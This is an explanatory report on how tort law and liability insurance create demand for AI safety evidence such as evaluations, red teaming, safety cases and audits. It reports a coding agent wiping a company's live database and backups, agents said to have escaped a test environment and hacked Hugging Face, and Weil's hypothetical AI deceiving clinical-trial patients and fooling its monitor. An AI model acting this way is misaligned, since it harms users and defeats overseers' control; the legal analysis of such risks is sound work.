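# Tort liability and AI insurance as sources of demand for technical safety evidence

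## What courts and insurers need to know about an AI system

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue those who harm them, for wrongs other than breach of contract. With liability insurance, a firm pays an insurer a set premium in advance, and the insurer pays if such a suit succeeds. Judges and insurers have long experience with car crashes and faulty machines, and know roughly what to ask about them. AI systems have a short record, change every few months, and behave in ways their makers cannot fully explain, so courts and insurers are unusually dependent on technical evidence about them.

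In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that builds software for car rental businesses, had an accident with a coding agent, a program in which an AI model writes and runs software with little supervision. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, one command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, wiped the live database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* adds that the newest surviving copy was three months old. The founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* lists the founder's complaints: Railway's system accepted the deletion without confirmation, the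 backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments.

Suppose PocketOS sued the model's developer, and the developer filed a claim with its insurer. A court would have to decide whether the developer owes PocketOS anything. The insurer would have to decide whether its policy covers the loss and what to charge the developer next year.

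### Who pays, and under which rule

The default rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, a company owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, although a contract can sometimes limit the duty (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). PocketOS would have to show that the developer fell below the standard of care, meaning the precautions a court expects of a reasonable firm in that position, and that this failure caused its loss. A model developer, an agent maker and a cloud provider were all involved, and each could blame the others.

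Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. US courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are reluctant to add to the list. Product liability, the law on defective goods, combines strict liability and negligence in proportions that vary by state, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Because of this uncertainty, plaintiffs plead both. In the Raine case, for example, a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide under both strict liability and negligence, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

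The standard economic model of accidents, from Steven Shavell's "Liability for Accidents" (2008), shows what each rule requires of a court. A firm spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* then happens with probability *p(x)*. Society's total cost is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care, *x\**, minimizes that total. Some invented figures for the coding agent, with a loss of $1 million if it wipes a customer's database, illustrate the model.

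| Precaution | Cost of care | Chance of the accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Confirmation step before deletions | $20,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Confirmation step and more testing | $60,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $80,000 |

A strictly liable developer bears the full amount in the last column, so it installs the confirmation step and nothing more. A developer facing a negligence rule makes the same choice if the court treats the confirmation step as reasonable care, because skipping the step leaves it with an expected bill of $100,000, while installing it costs $20,000 and ends its liability. Customers bear the remaining $30,000 of expected loss. Shavell concludes that a firm under negligence ignores this remaining loss when deciding how widely to sell, and so sells too much of a risky product.

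The rules also differ in what the court must find out. Under strict liability, in Shavell's account, it needs to establish only the harm and, as in any tort case, that the defendant caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine the right level of care and how much care the defendant took. Most courts rely on statutes, earlier cases, expert opinion and industry custom rather than calculating the right level of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

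If PocketOS won, it would receive compensatory damages, which cover a plaintiff's loss. Punitive damages are awarded on top of that, to punish or deter. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that US courts currently allow them only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Economists also see them as a way to make up for cases in which the person who caused the harm escapes liability. Under Shavell's model, if those who cause a kind of harm escape liability half the time, damages should be doubled in the cases that do reach judgment.

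### When the defendant cannot pay

All of this assumes the defendant can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe, which leaves it too little reason to avoid causing harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this formally. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because bankruptcy limits the loss to $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

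Suppose the developer in the table has assets of only $250,000. Under strict liability, taking no precautions now costs it an expected $25,000 (a 10% chance of losing everything). Installing the confirmation step costs an expected $27,500 ($20,000 plus a 3% chance of losing everything), so the developer skips it. Under negligence, the step costs $20,000 and ends the liability, so the developer installs it. This illustrates Shavell's finding that a shortage of assets weakens both rules, but weakens strict liability sooner.

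The largest AI companies are rich, but they face large claims. Insurance Journal (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million. One source said the true figure was much lower, and all agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). A physical catastrophe could cost far more than either figure. Weil told AXRP that existing policies top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for afterwards, and for such risks the threat of compensatory damages loses its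 force as a deterrent.

### The insurer's decision

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover an applicant, on what terms and at what price. The price is the premium, and the most the policy will pay out is the policy limit. To break even on claims from the developer in the table, an insurer covering the full loss must charge $30,000 if the confirmation step is in place and $100,000 if it is not. Expenses and profit are added to that amount. The insurer must also consider accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many policies at once. Thousands of firms may run agents on the same model, and a fault in it could cause losses at all of them in the same week.

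Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell's answer depends on whether the insurer can observe care. If it can, it will tie the premium to the developer's level of care. The developer then pays for both its precautions and its expected losses, as in the last column of the table, and chooses well. If it cannot, it will usually sell only partial cover, so that the customer keeps a stake in avoiding accidents. In the 1986 paper, Shavell contrasted safety devices, which an insurer can often verify at low cost, with the training a utility gives its nuclear operators, which may be much harder to judge. A coding agent has both kinds of safeguard. An insurer can easily check that the agent stops for confirmation before deleting a database, but it is much harder to establish how well the developer trained the underlying model to avoid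 reckless commands.

A judgment-proof firm may not want insurance. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets would have to pay a premium on $100,000 of cover, and 70% of that premium would buy protection against losses he could already escape through bankruptcy.

Whether an insurer pays for an AI loss depends as much on the policy's wording as on the risk. Affirmative cover names AI losses as insured, silent cover insures them only because the wording does not mention them, and an exclusion expressly leaves them out. Exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), while a few insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI failures. Silent cover is open to dispute because general liability policies typically pay only for an "occurrence", usually defined as an accident.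 Barnes & Thornburg's *insurance coverage for emerging ai and social media liabilities* describes a court reading that term narrowly when Meta sought cover for lawsuits over its social media products. Cyber policies have a different gap. No hacker attacked PocketOS, and Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers are still debating whether an autonomous system fits their definition of a cyber attacker.

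### What tests of AI systems produce

Four kinds of technical work could inform these decisions. One is evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might give the coding agent a thousand maintenance jobs in a copy of a customer's system and count the jobs in which it deletes data nobody asked it to delete. The result is a score or a failure rate for those jobs under those conditions.

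In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, perhaps by planting a misleading instruction in a file or leaving a password that grants broad access where the agent can find it. They produce a list of failures and the ways to provoke them. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the length of the list is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer will encounter one.

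A safety case sets out in writing why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, and backs that reasoning with evidence. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide it into three parts in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. A reviewer can challenge the written case before anyone relies on it. However, they concede that nobody yet knows how to write a complete and correct safety case for the most capable systems, or how to quantify the confidence it deserves.

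Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Researchers might look for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes reversible commands from irreversible ones, and check whether that pattern was present when the agent deleted the database. They produce an explanation, usually partial, of why the model acted as it did and whether it would do so again.

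### Evidence of care and estimates of risk

A court deciding a negligence claim needs evidence about whether the developer took reasonable precautions. An insurer setting a premium needs an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Some evidence serves both purposes, but a test can be excellent for one and nearly useless for the other.

The confirmation step in the table shows why. It costs $20,000 and guards against a $1 million loss, so it is worth installing if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than two percentage points. A court can find a developer negligent for skipping it without knowing whether the step would have cut that chance from 10% to 3% or from 40% to 15%. An insurer needs to know which, because the break-even premium with the step installed is $30,000 in the first case and $150,000 in the second.

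A red-teaming log might record forty ways of provoking a destructive command, each with the date engineers fixed it. A jury could reasonably conclude from that log that the company was careful. An underwriter would learn something about the company's habits but almost nothing about how often losses occur. Claims data have the opposite weakness. If customers' records showed one wiped database in every 10,000 weeks of use, an insurer could set a price, but the figure would not show whether the developer had taken every sensible precaution or ignored a cheap fix.

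In theory, the gap between what courts and insurers need is narrower. Shavell points out that calculating the right level of care generally requires knowing how the probability of an accident changes with precautions, which is a kind of risk estimate. Insurers ask about precautions too, because care affects the price and because they worry about moral hazard. But litigation so far has centred on conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints filed over two days in October 2026, eight of them by states. Among other things, the complaints accuse the company of rushing out models with insufficient safety testing. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that California sued the following month over OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging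 Face. The suit alleges that the company tested a dangerous product without proper oversight. Neither accusation depends on an estimate of the probability of harm. A court would need one if it adopted Weil's proposal to make developers pay punitive damages for catastrophes they risked but did not cause.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. It gains nothing in court by proving its care, but it has a financial reason to learn how many accidents to expect and which precautions would prevent them. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability leads firms to gather the socially optimal amount of such information. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts consider a firm's decision to investigate risk as well as the care it took.

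That result may not hold when firms can buy insurance. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, by Bajtelsmit and Thistle, summarises Shavell's finding, then adds insurers to the model and shows that a firm may prefer ignorance even when testing is free. For example, suppose a developer can insure an untested agent for $100,000 a year. A thorough test is equally likely to reveal a safe agent, with total costs of $20,000, or a dangerous one, with total costs of $160,000. Testing saves $10,000 on average because it leads to better precautions. A developer that cares only about average costs will run the test, but a risk-averse one may skip it and pay the certain $100,000. An insurer that wants the test result may have to make testing a condition of cover.

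## How safety tests become evidence in a lawsuit

To win a negligence claim against the developer, PocketOS would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. Records of safety testing could matter to all four, and the same record could help PocketOS on one point and the developer on another.

### Duty and foreseeability

The general duty of care protects people from injury and property from damage. It rarely covers purely financial loss, so PocketOS's claim could fail at the outset if a court decided that a deleted database is not damaged property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes several such gaps. For example, if a model repeatedly got into a company's database without damaging it, the company might spend heavily investigating the threat and have no claim in tort. Ramakrishnan wants courts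 to fill these gaps with a narrow new duty that would require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions, such as fraud, would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

Liability normally extends only to foreseeable harm, and test results can help show what a developer should have foreseen. Ramakrishnan draws a parallel with a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. A model's test log is the closest equivalent to an employment record. If the coding agent deleted data without permission in three of a thousand trial jobs, its developer would struggle to argue that the PocketOS accident was unforeseeable. The same log would help the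 developer show that it had tested with care, provided it had acted on the result. Published research can also make a harm foreseeable. Ramakrishnan cites experiments in which leading models deceived people in simulations.

Foreseeability also decides many misuse cases. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts tend not to hold a manufacturer liable when a third party misuses its product in a way the manufacturer could not have foreseen. That defence is harder for AI companies because they publicly warn about misuse of their models. OpenAI is trying a version of it in a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

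### Breach and the cost of a skipped test

The best-known formula for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A defendant breaches its duty if it skips a precaution for which

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so *P* is better read as the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the probability.

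Applying this to a skipped evaluation takes an extra step, because a test prevents harm only if it finds a flaw and someone fixes it. Suppose the coding agent's developer could have run an evaluation for $200,000, including the delay and any repairs. Before release, there was a 20% chance that the agent had a flaw that would make it wipe customers' databases. The evaluation would have caught such a flaw 75% of the time, and engineers would have fixed it in 80% of those cases. The evaluation therefore had a 12% chance of preventing the accidents (0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80). If the flaw would have cost customers $5 million, *P × L* is $600,000, which is three times the burden, so skipping the test was a breach.

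If the chance of a flaw were only 5%, *P × L* would fall to $150,000, and the developer would have acted reasonably. The verdict therefore depends on how likely a flaw seemed before release, and the best evidence of that would have come from the test the developer did not run. PocketOS would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as results for earlier models, warnings from staff, or tests that experts ran after the accident. A later test can show what an earlier one would have found, but only if the experts use the same model and a method that was available before release.

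### Industry custom

Jurors seldom see arithmetic like this. Asking what other developers did is much easier. If every major competitor tested its agents for destructive commands and this developer did not, a jury can find a breach without any calculation. The developer can also cite industry custom in its defence if nobody else ran the test.

Another of Hand's opinions limits that defence. In 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither crew heard the weather warnings that would have sent them into port. Most tugs at the time had no radio supplied by their owners, but Hand still held the owners of these two liable in 1932. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

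A developer therefore cannot excuse a skipped test merely by showing that its competitors skipped it. This matters in an industry with a few leading firms, where, as van der Merwe and colleagues warn, one company's carelessness can weaken the others' incentives to be careful. A published evaluation that any engineer can download and run is closely comparable to the radio sets in *T.J. Hooper*, which were cheap and already on sale. The comparison fails for a method that exists only in a rival's laboratory. Because models and tests change every few months, the parties would argue about which methods were available on the day of release.

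Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further than Hand did. Under one proposal, a developer would face extra damages or penalties for certain catastrophes if it had failed to use a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Its directors and officers could also be personally liable. Each developer would then have a strong reason to track what the most careful one was doing.

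### Causation and harm

PocketOS must also show that the breach caused its loss, which can be harder than proving the breach. It must usually show that proper care by the developer would, more likely than not, have avoided the loss. In the example, the flaw turned out to be real, so the 20% no longer matters. The evaluation would have had a 60% chance (0.75 × 0.80) of leading to a fix, so PocketOS wins. But if the evaluation would have caught the flaw only 60% of the time, that chance drops to 48% and PocketOS loses. Skipping the test would still be a clear breach under the Hand formula, since *P × L* would be $480,000 against a burden of $200,000. A developer who skips a test that catches some flaws but misses many can easily be negligent and still owe nothing.

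The most useful records here are logs of the instructions the agent received, the commands it ran and the permissions it had. With the original model and a copy of the customer's system, an expert could repeat the job several hundred times with and without a proposed safeguard. One repetition would prove little, because the same model can respond differently to the same instructions. In principle an expert could also look for the cause inside the model, though establishing it would take much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the model's behaviour.

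Some victims will have no logs to examine. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved. In the PocketOS case, the model developer could argue that Railway's decision to keep the backups with the live data caused most of the damage. But at least in California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, because a state law, AB 316, has barred that defence since January 2026.

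Harm is usually the least technical element to prove. PocketOS could prove much of its loss with the date of the surviving backup and the business it turned away during the outage.

### Defective design

Under product liability, a court looks at the product the developer sold. A plaintiff can claim that one unit was made incorrectly, that the whole design was unsafe or that the company gave inadequate warnings. A design claim is the natural one to bring over an AI model, because every customer uses the same model.

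In many states the plaintiff must identify a safer alternative design that would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost and without making the product unreasonably less useful. California requires less of plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

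For PocketOS, the obvious alternative is an agent that asks for confirmation before it deletes anything. An expert could build that version, give both agents the same thousand jobs and count the databases each one destroys. The expert would also have to count how many jobs each agent finishes and how often the safer one interrupts its user needlessly, because an agent that avoids accidents by refusing most work is not a reasonable alternative. This comparison costs far less than crashing cars, but it requires access to the model version in use on the day of the accident, and developers regularly retire old models.

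OpenAI argues in the Florida State litigation that these rules don't cover chatbots because ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability does not cover models a company uses only internally. That would exclude agents that escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did before they hacked Hugging Face. Negligence covers both situations, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers it.

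### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan would nevertheless borrow one idea from product liability. Many states let a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction, such as a new car whose brakes fail on the way home from the dealer. Under the proposed malfunction doctrine for negligence, a plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without expert witnesses or other proof of breach. The jury would be allowed, but not required, to find for the plaintiff.

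Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a person would and does something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. PocketOS would do better under the second, because wiping a customer's database by mistake is not a crime, but customers expect a model not to do it.

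The proposal is partly a response to a shortage of expert witnesses. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many still hold shares in those companies. Independent testing organizations depend on the developers' goodwill for access to models. A plaintiff with a strong case may therefore struggle to find a qualified expert who will testify. Under the malfunction doctrine, the developer would have more reason to produce technical evidence to persuade the jury that reasonable testing would have missed the fault.

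A malfunction may not suggest carelessness. Brakes on new cars almost never fail unless someone made a mistake, but if even the most thoroughly tested AI models occasionally do something outrageous, one bad incident is weak evidence of how carefully the developer worked. A rule that lets juries infer negligence from it then starts to resemble strict liability. Ramakrishnan might not object much, having argued that victims of the worst misbehaviour, such as a model encouraging suicide, should plausibly recover without proving fault. The objection is stronger for subtler failures.

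Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues in the Lawfare article *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that debates about regulating AI focus on the technology and neglect the people who create and manage it. A negligence suit examines what those people did, including who knew about a problem, who asked for more time, and who approved the release. Internal emails and testing schedules are therefore at least as important as test scores. However, AI developers have few agreed standards of good practice against which a court could judge their decisions. Another article by Choi, *AI Malpractice*, considers treating AI developers like doctors, whom courts generally judge by the customs of their own profession. Choi would reserve that more forgiving standard for areas where experts cannot agree. If they agree on baseline tests, ordinary reasonable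 care would apply, and under *T.J. Hooper* a court could find a developer negligent even if it had followed industry custom.

### Testing in the chatbot cases

The first major lawsuits over chatbots combine claims about the companies' conduct with claims about the products' design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI in a Florida federal court in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked. The complaint alleged that Google had considered similar technology too dangerous to release, and that the founders left and released it without adequate safeguards. The mother's case therefore relied on one company's earlier safety assessment as evidence of what another company knew.

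In May 2025 the judge denied the motions to dismiss for most of the claims and rejected a First Amendment defence at that stage. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided what testing Character.AI should have done. The ruling still helps later plaintiffs get past a motion to dismiss.

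Testing plays a much larger part in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google event. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If these allegations are true, they are the sort of evidence Choi has in mind, because they concern a choice by identifiable people and would matter even if the tests had gone perfectly.

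The complaint cites OpenAI's documentation for a later model, GPT-5, which suggests that the company originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% in those tests on handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several turns. The family's lawyers say that OpenAI built a product for long conversations and checked its safety almost entirely with isolated questions. They also quote a blog post, published on the day they filed the suit, in which OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

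The gap between the two scores is good evidence that the original test was a poor guide to ordinary use. It is weaker evidence of how much conversation length matters, because the later test may also have used harder examples. To establish that OpenAI was careless in 2024, the family would also have to show that a reasonable developer would have run longer tests by then, either because other developers did or because the tests cost little relative to the danger.

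On design, the complaint points to alternatives OpenAI had already built. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm. Days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced them with instructions to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care. The complaint adds that ChatGPT already refused some requests for copyrighted material, so a firm refusal was technically possible. OpenAI could reply that cutting off someone in distress is dangerous too, and a jury would need clinical evidence to decide which design was safer. The clinical evidence in the complaint includes a September 2025 recommendation from a group of clinicians that ChatGPT respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not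 human and directing the user to people who can help.

The dispute over causation will draw on OpenAI's monitoring data. The complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. That would help show that OpenAI had the information it needed to intervene. But the complaint also alleges that the systems gave the last photograph he sent a risk score of zero, which suggests that the detector was unreliable at a critical moment. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied causing the death, blamed misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

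*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (February 2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The suits share the question of whether GPT-4o was defective, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The cases had produced no verdict as of mid-October, when Bernard and Hendrix described further suits expected to join them. The Raines have changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reports in TIME.

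Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge in the suits eight state attorneys general filed that month is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. A favourable test score is useful to a defendant accused of carelessness, but in a deception case it becomes part of the accusation if the company advertised it knowing the test was unrealistic. Lawyers may well advise clients to write less down as a result. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so a state court may have to consider whether the way a safety test was conducted was itself wrongful.

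### Laws that require safety documents

A safety statute can settle what reasonable care required. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a law counts as a breach of duty if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. Some courts treat the violation only as strong evidence of a breach. Plaintiffs already use the doctrine in four of the eight cases covered by the motion to coordinate the ChatGPT suits, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

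Three states now have laws that could supply such standards for large frontier developers. The table is based on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main evidence it would create |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours |
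| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it. If a company commits in its framework to a particular evaluation before every release and then skips it, a plaintiff can point to a broken legal obligation without arguing about industry custom. But the law is aimed at catastrophes, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A judge could reasonably decide that it was not meant to protect PocketOS from losing a database. The framework would still be useful evidence of what the company itself considered careful.

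A developer that follows the framework can still be sued. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts usually treat regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature decides otherwise. A company that wrote an undemanding framework for itself and followed it could still lose. An Illinois audit might help a jury recognize that a framework was undemanding, since neither side would have hired the auditor for the lawsuit. Such audits would ease the shortage of experts that worries Ramakrishnan, at least if plaintiffs can obtain the reports.

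The European Union has gone further in helping plaintiffs with evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. Liability is strict, but a victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Once the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The last presumption closely resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, but a European court must find a defect if the company fails to rebut it, whereas an American jury could disregard the malfunction.

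The directive also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown it to be likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good test records. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence fails if a published evaluation would have revealed the defect. PocketOS could not use these rules, because only individuals can claim under the directive and it does not cover data used for professional purposes.

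### Protection in return for disclosure or certification

Other proposals would reward developers for publishing safety documents by limiting their liability. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. A developer would gain immunity from many civil suits if it published the specification that governs its model's behaviour and a model card describing the model's training, testing and limits. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly. The bill went to committee and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

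California's SB 813, also introduced in 2025, would have allowed state-approved private organizations to examine and certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not pass that year, and the state adopted SB 53 instead.

The two bills would create demand for different evidence. To qualify under the RISE Act, a developer must disclose its test results, but they need not be good. A doctor who reads that a diagnostic model misses one tumour in ten can decide whether to rely on it, but the patient, who bears the risk, probably never sees the document. Under SB 813, certifiers would have had to judge whether the results were good enough, so the bill's effect would have depended on how strict they were. A certifier that competes for developers' business has a reason to be lenient. Van der Merwe and colleagues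 accept that legislatures may let compliance shield a company from liability, but urge caution, partly because rules fall behind fast-moving technology while courts can judge each case on its facts.

Ramakrishnan proposes penalties instead of the protection these bills offer. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would owe damages beyond the victim's loss if it had not hired competent, independent experts to periodically investigate that kind of risk. A developer that had hired them would still have to compensate the victim. The proposal would therefore keep developers' incentive to prevent harm while giving them a reason to pay for independent testing.

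The largest developers have since agreed to hire outside auditors without any such law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would do so and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, but if all six companies keep them, a plaintiff could cite independent auditing as industry custom against any developer that goes without it. Ramakrishnan also argues that companies that make safety promises to governments should not later be able to deny that they owed the public the care they promised. By that reasoning, a company that made the commitment and then ignored its auditor's warnings would be in a worse position than one that had promised nothing.

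## Punitive damages for catastrophes that have not happened

Gabriel Weil showed on AXRP how far a company's interests can diverge from society's, using the example of a developer that can release a model with a 50% chance of earning it $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, losing eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the expected cost to society is $80 billion, which exceeds the expected earnings of $50 billion. But a developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 and it would release the model.

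Compensatory damages cannot deter uninsurable risks such as human extinction. Nobody would be left to sue after extinction, and even a smaller disaster could stop the courts from working. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages to lawsuits over accidents small enough for them to pay for.

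The proposal would extend the economic case for punitive damages from harms that escaped liability to harms that never happened. Weil mentioned a rough parallel on AXRP from criminal law, where attempted murder carries a longer sentence than an assault with no sign of intent to kill.

### A clinical trial that goes wrong

In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug and struggles to recruit participants honestly. It deceives or coerces patients into taking part rather than reporting the problem to the people in charge, and some of the patients fall ill and sue. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that the system fools a weaker but more trusted AI system that was supposed to monitor it.

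The developer can afford to compensate these patients. But the accident shows that the system would deceive people to reach a goal, and it might have waited for a chance to do much more damage. Perhaps it did not wait because its goals were narrow or it planned only a short way ahead. Weil argues that the developer could not have been confident of those limits before release, since it presumably thought the system would not deceive anyone. If releasing the system ran a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay one millionth of the cost of human extinction, divided among the patients. A developer that could prove it had good reason to expect only small failures might owe much less, though Weil doubts that many could.

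The patients must first win their ordinary claim. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil predicts that a court applying negligence would ask whether some off-the-shelf technique would have prevented the injury. It would probably not ask whether anyone should have released such a system when so little is known about making one safe. Weil therefore wants strict liability as well, and has helped draft bills in Rhode Island and New York that would impose it. Under the bills, a developer would be liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended or could reasonably have anticipated the result.

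### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff |
| N | Expected harm from the uninsurable catastrophes that the defendant's conduct risked |
| CP | The plaintiff's own compensatory damages |
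| CT | Total expected harm, from the same conduct, that the defendant could pay for |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury |
| EA | Average of that elasticity across all the harms the defendant could pay for |

Elasticity (EP) here measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

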